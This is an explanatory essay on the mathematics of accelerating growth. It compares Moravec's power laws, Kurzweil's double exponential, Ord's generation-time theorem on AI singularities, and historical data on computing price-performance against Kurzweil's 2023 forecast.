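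So growth has to leave all of these curves at some point, but Sandberg objects to the economists that the existence of a limit does not show which curve growth follows until then. Kurzweil's own estimate of the limits supports this objection. In 2001, he expected computing to stay well short of the limits of matter and energy during this century and to reach them within a couple of centuries. Limits that far away are no reason to expect a logarithm in the growth equation now.

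Removing the singularity does not necessarily make growth slower. Suppose Moravec's power law has an exponent of 1.1, and that it and Kurzweil's double exponential both start at 1 and grow equally fast at first. The power law then has a singularity at t = 10. By t = 5, it has grown by a factor of 1,024, and the double exponential by a factor of about 10⁶⁴. The double exponential stays ahead until the last instant before the singularity, so a civilisation with physical limits would reach them much sooner on Kurzweil's curve.

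### How narrow the escape is

Moravec found that a small change to Kurzweil's equation undoes it. If the logarithmic factor is squared, the equation and its solution are

dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)²

x = exp(t/(1 − t))

and x becomes infinite at t = 1. Squaring only the logarithm, so that the factor is 1 + (ln x)², gives exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

The substitution u = ln x turns the equation dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)ᵖ into du/dt = (1 + u)ᵖ, a power law for the logarithm of x. When p is 1, the logarithm grows exponentially and x grows double exponentially. When p is above 1, the logarithm reaches infinity at a finite date, and so does x. Kurzweil rejected exponents above 1 for knowledge itself, but to avoid a singularity he also needs an exponent of no more than 1 for the logarithm, and his arguments are not precise enough to establish that.

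With p = 1.1, for example, the singularity comes at t = 10. When x has grown a millionfold, the growth rate is about 19 times its starting value, compared with 15 for Kurzweil's equation. A rough analogy with networks or chess is not precise enough to establish a difference of that size.

Moravec also found equations that give even faster growth without a singularity. Multiplying x(1 + ln x) by a further factor, 1 + ln(1 + ln x), gives a triple exponential, exp(exp(eᵗ − 1) − 1), which is still finite at every date. A fourth, similar factor gives a quadruple exponential. In each case, raising the last factor to any power above 1 brings back a singularity. Moravec wondered what function an endless product of such factors would approach, and guessed that it would be only infinitesimally short of a singularity.

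### Four curves that start alike

The next table compares an exponential, Kurzweil's double exponential, the hyperbola and the curve with the squared logarithm. All four start at 1 with the same growth rate.

| t | eᵗ | exp(eᵗ − 1) | 1/(1 − t) | exp(t/(1 − t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.111 | 1.111 | 1.118 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 | 2.72 |
| 0.75 | 2.12 | 3.06 | 4 | 20.1 |
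| 0.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 | about 8,100 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 | about 10⁴³ |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 7.39 | 595 | none | none |

The double exponential and the hyperbola are the closest pair. They have the same value, slope and curvature at the start, and the difference between them initially grows only as t³/6. Halfway to the singularity they still differ by less than 5 per cent, which is smaller than the uncertainty in most historical estimates of computing power.

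A longer record does not necessarily distinguish the formulas, because a forecaster can adjust the constants in each. For example, in 2001 Kurzweil gave doubling times of three years for 1910 to 1950, two years for 1950 to 1966, and one year at the time of writing. If the first two figures apply to the middle of their periods, 1930 and 1958, and the third to 2000, both a double exponential and a power law can be fitted to the first and last figures. The doubling time shrinks by a constant percentage each year on the double exponential, which gives 1.9 years for 1958, and falls in a straight line on the power law, which gives 2.2 years. Both round to the two years that Kurzweil reported. But in 2035 the double exponential has a doubling time of seven months, whereas the power law, with an exponent of only about 1.04, becomes infinite.

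Moravec used no historical data in his 2003 note, but Kurzweil writes in the appendix that the trends to date match a double exponential process, and he treats this as evidence against the curves with a singularity. His doubling times fit a double exponential and the power law about equally well, so they are evidence against a plain exponential but not against a singularity.

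## The general test for a singularity and the time each cycle takes

Moravec and Kurzweil solved their growth equations one at a time. A single test for a singularity works for any equation of the form dx/dt = f(x), including those with no closed-form solution. It also shows how little we can learn from a stretch of data about whether growth is heading for a singularity.

### The blow-up condition

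When a quantity of size x grows at speed f(x), a small further gain dx takes a time of dx/f(x), just as a short stretch of road takes a driver its length divided by the speed. Adding up these times gives the time needed to grow from a starting size x₀ to a larger size X:

t(X) = ∫ dx/f(x), with x running from x₀ to X

If t(X) stays below some finite value T however large X becomes, then x passes every size before T, and growth has a finite-time singularity. If t(X) increases without limit, x is finite at every date. Ord calls this test the blow-up condition. It requires f to be positive at every size from x₀ upwards and the integral of 1/f(x) up to infinity to be finite. Mathematicians call the integral test Osgood's criterion. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) use it in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* to ask when AI progress could run away.

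The next table applies the test to four growth rates. Each curve starts at x = e, about 2.72, so that ln x starts at 1.

| f(x) | Time to reach X | X = 10⁶ | X = 10¹⁰⁰ | X = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | ln X − 1 | 12.8 | 229 | 2,302 | never |
| x ln x | ln(ln X) | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.7 | never |
| x (ln x)² | 1 − 1/ln X | 0.93 | 0.996 | 0.9996 | 1 |
| x^1.001 | 999 − 1000/X^0.001 | 12.7 | 205 | 899 | 999 |

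A growth rate of x^1.001 leads to a singularity and a growth rate of x ln x does not, even though the x ln x curve rises much faster at first. It reaches 10¹⁰⁰⁰ at t = 7.7, when the x^1.001 curve is only at about 6,500. Up to a million, the x^1.001 curve is almost indistinguishable from a plain exponential.

Ihor Kendiukhov notes in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* that no single function marks the boundary between growth rates that produce a singularity and those that don't. For any growth rate that produces one, another rises more slowly and still does. Moravec's ever longer products of logarithms get closer to the boundary, but none of them produces a singularity.

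Whether a singularity occurs depends only on how f behaves at very large x. Growing from one finite size to another takes a finite time as long as f is positive in between, so changing f only for x below a trillion, say, would change the date of a singularity but not whether one occurs. Ord therefore expects small disturbances, such as an added constant or a slight wobble in f, to make no difference unless they push f down to zero somewhere. He also points out that an upward-curving f doesn't guarantee a singularity. For example, x ln x curves upward everywhere but doesn't produce one.

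A curve can also grow more slowly than a hyperbola and still be singular. The equation dx/dt = eˣ, starting from zero, has the solution

x = −ln(1 − t)

which becomes infinite at t = 1. When only a millionth of the time remains, the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) has reached a million and this curve only 13.8. It eventually falls behind every hyperbola, including those with tiny powers such as 1/(1 − t)^0.001, and catches up only at the final instant. This is the curve Moravec found for knowledge when computers do all the research. It stays low for so long because eˣ is so steep: growing from 13.8 to infinity takes a millionth of a unit of time, so x has no need to be any higher before then.

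### What a measured elasticity can prove

The elasticity of a growth rate f(x) is the percentage by which f(x) rises when x rises by one per cent. It equals x f′(x)/f(x), where f′ is the slope of f. For a power law xʳ, the elasticity is r at every size, so an elasticity above 1 means a singularity. If AI progress follows a power law, measuring its elasticity would therefore show whether it leads to a singularity.

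Kurzweil's type of equation shows why that can fail. The slope of x ln x is ln x + 1, so its elasticity is

x(ln x + 1)/(x ln x) = 1 + 1/ln x

This elasticity is above 1 at every size where the equation gives growth (1.43 at x = 10, 1.145 at a thousand and 1.072 at a million), but there is no singularity. For x (ln x)², which does have a singularity, the elasticity is 1 + 2/ln x, or 1.145 at a million. An elasticity of 1.145 can therefore occur with or without a singularity.

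Suppose an index x of AI capability stands at a million, doubles every year, and has a measured elasticity of 1.072. If the growth rate is a power law in x, the index becomes infinite in about 20 years. If the growth rate is proportional to x ln x, the index reaches about 2 × 10¹⁶ in that time and is doubling every 4.4 months. After five years, the elasticity would still be 1.072 in the power-law case but would have fallen to 1.056 in the x ln x case. No existing measure of AI progress could reliably detect that difference.

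A singularity does follow if the elasticity stays above some fixed number greater than 1, such as 1.01, at all sizes beyond a certain point. Jafari and colleagues prove this by comparing the growth rate with a power law that lies below it. They propose that AI developers estimate the elasticity from their own records of computing, power use and benchmark scores. These records can support or weaken the case for a power law over the range they cover, but the theorem depends on the elasticity at all larger sizes. A low measured elasticity doesn't rule out a singularity either. If the growth rate is constant until the size x reaches a million and proportional to x² after that, any measurements would probably be made while the elasticity is still zero.

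Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity and one below 1 as limited evidence against, but he would also look at how the elasticity has been changing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a similar caution, based on a model with delayed feedback. In that model, a feedback gain above 1 amplifies small disturbances to the path of progress but does not by itself imply indefinite growth. Rapid progress is not good evidence of such a gain, because research can be fast with little feedback. The paper therefore recommends measuring both the gain and how much harder further advances become over successive development cycles.

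### Improvement in discrete cycles

In a growth equation, feedback is instantaneous, so every small gain in capability speeds up research at once. But AI developers work in cycles, designing and training a system and then using it to help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He compares AI research to a microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are short enough for a continuous equation to work well, but cycles in AI research can last months or years.

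Suppose every cycle takes one year and adds x² to capability x. The continuous equation dx/dt = x², starting from x = 1, reaches infinity after one year. In yearly cycles, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and exceeds ten trillion after six years. This growth is double exponential, with no singularity.

If every cycle takes the same time, no rule for the size of the gains can produce a singularity, because only finitely many cycles fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Even if each cycle adds eˣ to a capability of x, so that capability grows as a tower of exponentials with one more level per cycle, it remains finite at every date. The same holds if cycle times vary but never fall below some positive minimum.

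The result also holds when capability improves continuously rather than in sudden jumps. Ord considers a delay equation in which the present growth rate depends on capability one generation time ago. If the delay is a year, this year's growth depends only on last year's capability, which was finite, so capability is still finite at the end of this year. The same reasoning applies to every later year.

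A singularity becomes possible when generation times shrink towards zero. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Capability has a finite-time singularity if and only if

- the generation times of all the cycles add up to a finite total, and
- capability eventually exceeds every finite level as the cycles continue.

He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and they can't produce infinite capability. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many cycles can't take it past that bound. The two conditions together are also sufficient. When the generation times have a finite sum, infinitely many cycles finish before a fixed date, and when capability is unbounded, for any level of capability, one of those cycles exceeds it.

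Yudkowsky's cycles of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on meet the Zeno condition, but cycles of 2/n years do not, because their total grows without limit. If cycles shorten only because the machines get faster, their speed must grow more than proportionally to the number of generations to meet the condition. The margin required again involves the products of logarithms from Moravec's equations.

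Larger gains cannot compensate for cycles that shorten too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. Suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability x by 2ˣ. Starting from 1, capability reaches about 10⁶²⁰ after four cycles, which take 2.1 units of time. But there is never a singularity, because the cycle times add up to infinity. Now suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to capability. The cycle times add up to about 100.6 and the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity at 100.6. But one unit of time before it, after some 10²⁰⁰ cycles, capability has risen by only about 460. Whether growth leads to a singularity is thus a poor guide to how fast progress is at any stage people might live through.

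The theorem also complicates the use of doubling times. Suppose capability starts at 2 and reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 after successive yearly cycles. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so its average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and then 1.5. Doubling times in a sequence that ends in a singularity can fall through the same values, but there capability doubles only once at each rate, while here it spends a full year at each. A forecaster who saw only the doubling times could mistake this double exponential for a hyperbola. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

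### What happens when cycles stop getting shorter

Suppose that each cycle doubles capability and that successive cycles take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the times kept halving, capability would become infinite after 48 months. But if some part of the work, such as training the new system, can't take less than a month, the sixth cycle would take a month instead of about three weeks, and so would every later cycle.

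| Months since the start | Capability if cycles keep halving | Capability with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 48 | infinite | 64 |
| 60 | none | 262,144 |
| 120 | none | about 3 × 10²³ |

The last column counts only completed cycles. At month 48, the sixth cycle has ended and the seventh is half finished. From month 46.5, growth is exponential: capability doubles every month, or grows 4,096-fold a year. With the original 24-month cycles, capability would have grown only 32-fold in ten years.

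A lower floor changes the timing very little. If cycles could shrink to one day, they would stop shortening about a day and a half before month 48, with capability at 1,024. Capability would then double every day. A lower floor makes the hyperbola fit for longer and makes the exponential growth that follows faster.

Once cycle time reaches its floor, growth is exponential only because each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor. Growth would be linear if each cycle added a fixed amount, and double exponential if each cycle squared capability. In a continuous equation, super-exponential growth without a singularity needs a growth rate in the narrow gap between x and the slowest-growing functions that produce a singularity. With a fixed generation time, such growth occurs whenever the gain per cycle grows more than proportionally with capability, which is why Ord considers it the default.

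The theorem doesn't settle whether generation times have a floor, which is an empirical question. Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips may take decades, and improving the methods of pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Rewriting a scaffold, the software that organises how a model works through a task, may take seconds, but he thinks an AI that kept rewriting its own scaffold without changing the underlying model would soon run out of improvements. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* gives a similar ranking, with the shortest delays in software, mainly from training new models, and the longest in chip production, which requires new factories. For a singularity, some cycle would need to shrink towards zero and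 keep producing gains indefinitely, but the fastest cycles seem the least likely to keep producing gains.

### Phases and ceilings

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases, which are explained by a minimum generation time and a maximum capability. Growth is first exponential at a human pace. It then enters its only super-exponential phase, which lasts while generation times fall towards machine speed. No simple accelerating curve would fit this phase to its end, because the growth rate rises more and more slowly as it approaches its machine-paced value. Growth is then exponential at the machine pace until capability nears its maximum and levels off.

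The ceiling could have several causes. An ideal reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Its resources would also be limited, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. Current technology may impose lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same chips. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down, and flaws in the system that starts the explosion may end the process early. Ord objects to discussions that assume an explosion would reach the limits of intelligence itself and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing. If lower ceilings apply, different explosions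 could end at different levels.

To include a ceiling in a growth equation, one subtracts a term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels the growth:

dx/dt = f(x) − g(x)

Growth stops at the size where g equals f. The familiar S-shaped logistic curve has f(x) = kx and g(x) = kx²/K, so it levels off at K. If instead dx/dt can't exceed some maximum, the curve approaches a straight line. If the percentage growth rate has a maximum, the curve approaches an exponential, as in the example with the one-month floor.

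Jafari and colleagues try to derive limits of this kind from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature, so a data centre with limited power can process only a limited amount of information per second. They write the growth rate as the amount of processing multiplied by a factor for how effectively the system turns it into improvement. Their theorem excludes a singularity if the amount of processing is limited and the effectiveness factor would not meet the blow-up condition if it were the whole growth rate. If effectiveness rose with the square of capability, the theorem would therefore not exclude a singularity, even in a data centre with a fixed power supply. Excluding one would then require a ceiling on effectiveness or a minimum generation time.

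### Changing the measure of capability

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the shape of its growth might seem to be a matter of convention. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line for decades. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity that gives the odds of one player beating another, and that quantity has grown exponentially. The linear and exponential descriptions are equally correct.

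Whether growth has a singularity is less sensitive to such choices. If x becomes infinite at a certain date, so does ln x, and if x is finite at every date, so is ln x. For example, suppose capability follows dx/dt = x² and a researcher records u = ln x instead. Dividing by x gives du/dt = x, and therefore

du/dt = eᵘ

This is the slow singular curve from earlier, and its singularity falls on the same date as the hyperbola's. Similarly, if dx/dt = x ln x, then u = ln x satisfies du/dt = u. So u grows exponentially, and neither u nor x has a singularity.

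Elasticity depends on how growth is measured. A quantity that grows exponentially has an elasticity of 1, but its logarithm rises at a constant rate and has an elasticity of 0. Jafari and colleagues claim that their elasticities stay the same under any rescaling of benchmark losses that preserves their order. This can't be true in general, because with a single benchmark such a rescaling could turn capability into its logarithm. So researchers who agree on all the data could still disagree about whether the elasticity is above 1.

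Ord's result applies to pairs of measures that he calls similar, meaning that if either grows without bound, so does the other. Some pairs are not similar. For example, a machine that reaches 100 per cent reliability has an infinite average time between failures, but the machine itself is only unusual, not infinite in any way. Ord puts METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, in the same category. He borrows the distinction from physics, where the equations for a black hole seemed to contain an infinity at its edge until physicists traced it to their choice of coordinates. He adds that even unlimited computing efficiency might leave an AI system weak at work whose quality no algorithm can check.

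### How far a singular model can be right

Several models do derive a singularity from AI that improves itself. In Kendiukhov's model, human engineers improve AI at a steady exponential rate until it matches them. AI then takes over the engineering, and its level A grows according to dA/dt = kA². He assumes that humans start 100 times ahead and that AI performance doubles every 18 months, so AI matches them after about 10 years and becomes infinite 2.2 years later. Counting from 2019, that is around 2030, which he presents as a lower bound. He also shows that there is no singularity if growth depends only logarithmically on the AI engineer's ability.

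The last 2.2 years of this model are hard to reconcile with any minimum length for a real development cycle. Each doubling takes half the time remaining, so the tenth doubling after AI matches its engineers would take less than 19 hours. If each doubling needs a new system, that time would have to cover designing, training and testing it. Jafari and colleagues start from separate updates, but they obtain their continuous equation by letting the time between updates shrink to zero, which is the assumption Ord doubts.

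The random model of Li and colleagues also has no minimum wait. When all improvements are of equal size, the average waiting times shrink by a constant factor, so their total is finite. Even for an observer who knows all the model's constants, the uncertainty in the date remains a constant fraction of the time remaining. If the observer is unsure how far the exponent lies above 1, the expected wait can be infinite even though the singularity is certain to come, because the date moves later without limit as the exponent approaches 1.

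In that model, chance affects only the date of the explosion because every improvement is positive. Kendiukhov adds random fluctuations that can also reduce capability. In his simulations, large fluctuations delayed the explosion far beyond its date without noise, and in some runs it did not arrive within the simulated period. They also made hyperbolic growth look exponential. How much confidence a singular equation deserves therefore depends partly on whether AI development can lose capability or only be delayed.

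Ord and Sandberg agree that a singular model can accurately describe growth before the model breaks down. Sandberg adds that the model's fit to past and present growth matters more than its behaviour at infinity, and that singularities "appear to be generic" in models where growth brings increasing returns.

A simple calculation supports them when the only limit is a distant ceiling. Suppose capability x starts at 1 and follows dx/dt = x², with a singularity due in three years. Adding a ceiling at a million changes the equation to dx/dt = x² − x³/10⁶. The original equation would still be an excellent guide for almost the whole rise, because its solution, a hyperbola, stays within about 10 per cent of the true curve until capability has grown 10,000-fold. The true curve reaches half a million only 19 minutes after the hyperbola becomes infinite.

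If generation time has a floor, a singular model can stop fitting much earlier. With the one-month floor, the halving sequence is no longer accurate after a 32-fold increase, no matter how high the ceiling is. So the usefulness of a singular model depends on which limit is reached first, and by how much.

Ord warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, with no other change in the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. He also considers a capability measure whose monthly growth rate rises from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and so on. This measure follows exp(0.05t²), with t in months, and has no singularity, but it grows more than a thousandfold in the first year and about three trillionfold in two.

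## The price of computing since 1900, as charted and as later measured

Kurzweil's claim that doubling times shrank from three years to one is based on a chart of computing prices. Economists and statisticians have since studied the same trend with other methods, and enough time has passed to compare his forecasts with the chips that manufacturers later sold.

### Moravec's measure of computing power

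Charting the price of computing from adding machines to microprocessors requires a common unit of performance. Moravec proposed one in *Mind Children* (1988). In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus found no other attempt to measure performance over so long a period.

Moravec defined a machine's power as the information it delivers per second. Information here means surprise: an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. He considered only additions and multiplications, in a ratio of seven to one, which gives

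power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The formula divides the number of bits per instruction by the average time an instruction takes. Suppose a machine performs a million additions per second, takes five times as long to multiply, uses 32-bit words and has 640 bits of memory. Each instruction then counts as about 47 bits and takes 1.5 microseconds on average, so the machine delivers about 32 million bits per second. Nordhaus rates it at 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second.

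This measure needs only a few figures, which exist for almost every computer back to 1940 and for some earlier calculators. But it leaves out any gains from better software and most of what modern computers do.

Later studies relied heavily on Moravec's data. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the list of sources for the 2005 version of Kurzweil's chart, includes *Mind Children* and Moravec's list of processors. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, traces much of Nordhaus's early data to Moravec, along with most of a data set by Koh and Magee that other researchers have reused. These studies are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

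### Five kinds of hardware

Kurzweil's 2001 chart shows, on a logarithmic scale, how many instructions per second $1,000 buys in constant dollars. In STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a transcript from a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, the investor Steve Jurvetson explains that the points are the products with the best price-performance of their time, and that other products would fill the area below them. Kurzweil's recent version shows calculations per second per dollar from 1939 to 2023. He says in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* that it also uses each year's leading computer.

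Kurzweil's 2001 chart covers five kinds of hardware, which he calls paradigms. The first is the electromechanical calculator, which the US Census used in 1890. Relay machines came next, then vacuum tubes (used in the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS), separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. In Kurzweil's account, each paradigm follows an S-curve and levels off as it approaches its limits, but by then another technology is ready to take over, so the overall trend continues.

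Successive S-curves can produce any of the growth curves discussed. Suppose each hardware technology improves price-performance a thousandfold and then gives way to the next. If each lasts 20 years, the overall trend is exponential. If the first lasts 20 years and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, the trend is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after 40 years. Successive S-curves therefore explain how growth can outlast a single technology, but not why it should be double exponential.

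The paradigms have not become steadily shorter either. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, dates the vacuum-tube machines in his data from 1942 to 1961, the transistor machines from 1956 to 1979, and the microprocessors from 1971 onwards. Microprocessors have already lasted longer than the other two combined. Nordhaus found it remarkable that three decades of extraordinary progress had come from improving one basic technology.

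Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth paradigm. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), which extends his chart, instead describes the lead passing from central processing units (CPUs), which run ordinary programs, to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, and then to chips that companies designed for neural networks. All of these are integrated circuits, but they differ in the type of calculation they do cheaply.

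### Kurzweil's formula

Kurzweil summarised the chart in a formula, which he printed in both the 2001 essay and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900, the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 buys a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second. In 2000, it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The first term, which is the number of powers of ten by which S exceeds 10⁻¹¹, grows by a factor of 3.4 per century, or 1.2 per cent a year. S is a double exponential because this term itself grows exponentially.

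| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 |

The doubling time is 4.1 years divided by 3.4^((year − 1900)/100), so it halves about every 57 years. It is 2.8 years in 1930 and 2.0 in 1958. These values agree with the three and two years Kurzweil read off his chart for the periods around those dates. He used the formula to predict that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023.

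Between 1900 and 2000, the formula rises by a factor of about 250 trillion, far more than other estimates. Nordhaus's 2001 study put the improvement since 1900 at a factor of between one and five trillion, and in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil himself spoke of a trillionfold increase per dollar over the last century. A note in the 2001 essay may explain much of the difference. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's figures assume the kind of calculation that neural networks need, which he expected special hardware to do at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor.

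### A break around 1945

Nordhaus found an abrupt change in the middle of what Kurzweil, describing the chart to the museum, called a smooth progression over 110 years. Nordhaus's 2007 study covers 253 devices and uses manual calculation as its unit, which is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80. He used addition speed for the oldest machines, Moravec's and similar formulas for early computers, and standard sets of test programs for later ones, then linked the results into one index. His costs include both buying and operating a machine.

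Errors could have built up at each link, so Nordhaus tested the index directly. A colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a personal computer. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as powerful by the index, which is close agreement over so large a range.

Nordhaus found little progress before the Second World War. The cost of computation fell by about 0.6 per cent a year, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable overall as a skilled clerk. In Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan, adding 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, compared with his opponent's 120.

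Then costs began to fall very fast. The break most likely came in 1944, although neighbouring years are also consistent with the data. The next table converts Nordhaus's rates into doubling times for price-performance and compares them with Kurzweil's formula.

| Period | Doubling time in years, from Nordhaus's rates | Kurzweil's formula, near the middle of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | over 100 | 3.2 (in 1920) |
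| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

After 1945, the doubling times lengthened for three decades, dropped sharply and then lengthened again. Nordhaus could not explain the slower progress of the 1960s and 1970s. The fast decade after 1985 is some evidence of acceleration, but it came from improvements to the microprocessor, not a new paradigm.

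A single change in the growth rate can easily look like steady acceleration. Suppose price-performance stays constant until 1944 and then doubles every 1.5 years. The average doubling time is 12.5 years for 1900–1950, 2.4 years for 1925–1975 and 1.5 years for 1950–2000. Someone comparing these averages would conclude that growth had sped up throughout the century, though the rate changed only once. On a logarithmic chart with scattered points, a double exponential would pass smoothly through the bend at 1944.

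How much of Kurzweil's acceleration is due to such a break depends on the years before 1940, for which the data are poor. His formula has price-performance growing about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. At Nordhaus's rate, it would have grown by less than a third. Another series, which AI Impacts read off a graph based largely on Moravec's data, shows a 250-fold rise over 48 years. Nordhaus obtained information on 32 technologies from before 1940 but trusted the price and performance figures for only 12. He also found that estimates for early machines could differ by a factor of three, which is far too little to explain the differences among the three results. The choice of machines and the treatment of operating costs therefore probably matter more.

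### Testing the curves against each other

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, compared the possible curves statistically. They used Koh and Magee's data on information storage, data transmission and calculation. For each technology they studied performance and performance per dollar, which gave six series, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the points that set a new record, so they did not need complete information on inferior products.

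Their main curve was

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where α and β set the level and growth rate, and λ sets the shape. Differentiating gives dy/dt = βy^(1−λ). This is Moravec's power law, with an exponent above 1, and so a singularity, whenever λ is negative. In all six series, λ came out negative by a statistically significant amount. The test allowed for the fact that errors in neighbouring years tend to be similar, which makes such a result harder to obtain by accident.

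This rejects a plain exponential but doesn't establish a singularity. Nagy and colleagues also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a curve made of two exponentials that meet at a break, whose date they estimated from the data. They compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable constants. The two exponentials scored better than the power law on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the power law on four. All these differences were too small to be conclusive, and the estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to use as forecasts.

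A century of data, covering three kinds of technology, was not enough to choose among the three remaining possibilities, which have very different implications. Growth could be heading for a singularity, it could be double exponential, or it could have sped up once and been exponential ever since. Nagy and colleagues cautioned that all their curves describe the past and may predict badly. They singled out the curve with a break as likely to predict poorly, because it gives no reason why another break should not follow.

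The storage and transmission series cover technologies other than Moravec's processors, so they make it less likely that the departure from a plain exponential comes only from his choice of machines.

### The forecast for 2023

Kurzweil's later figures are well below what his formula gives. In his April 2024 TED talk, which The Singju Post transcribed, the last computer on the chart is a Google machine that performs 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. For $1,000, that is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about 80 times less than the formula gives for 2023. He also mentioned a new Nvidia chip that performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, about 45 times less than the formula gives for 2024.

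These figures depend on low numerical precision. The Google machine is probably the TPU v5e, a chip for neural networks with a peak speed of 393 trillion calculations per second on 8-bit numbers. A price of about $3,000 would give Kurzweil's figure. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, which defends his trend, estimates a higher price and obtains 8.3 × 10¹³ calculations per second for $1,000. For Nvidia's H100, also with 8-bit numbers, it gives 1.29 × 10¹⁴. Such chips reach these speeds only in their matrix-multiplication units. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and the scientific programs in Nordhaus's tests need far more precision.

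Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards assumed cheap neural-network calculations, so a neural-network chip is the right kind of machine to compare with them. Because the comparison uses such a chip, he can't attribute the shortfall to the use of ordinary processors. Inflation wouldn't explain it either, because US consumer prices rose by only about 70 per cent between 2001 and 2023.

An ordinary computer that Kurzweil bought around 2003 shows how much the change in the type of calculation matters. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Lila Rieber, quotes Kurzweil's reply to the critic Ilkka Tuomi. In it, Kurzweil mentioned that he had recently bought a 1,000-MIPS computer for $2,000, which is half a billion instructions per second for $1,000. The figure for the Google machine is 260,000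 times higher, which amounts to 18 doublings in 20 years, or one about every 1.1 years. On this reckoning, the yearly doubling that he described in 2001 continued almost unchanged.

But this compares ordinary instructions with 8-bit multiplications. He estimated that neural-network calculations were already 100 times cheaper, so $1,000 would have bought 50 billion of them per second in 2003. On that basis, the increase is 2,600-fold, or about 11 doublings, at 1.8 years each. The formula predicts between 19 and 20 doublings over those 20 years. So if his factor of 100 was right, price-performance for neural networks was at first higher than the formula predicts and later far lower.

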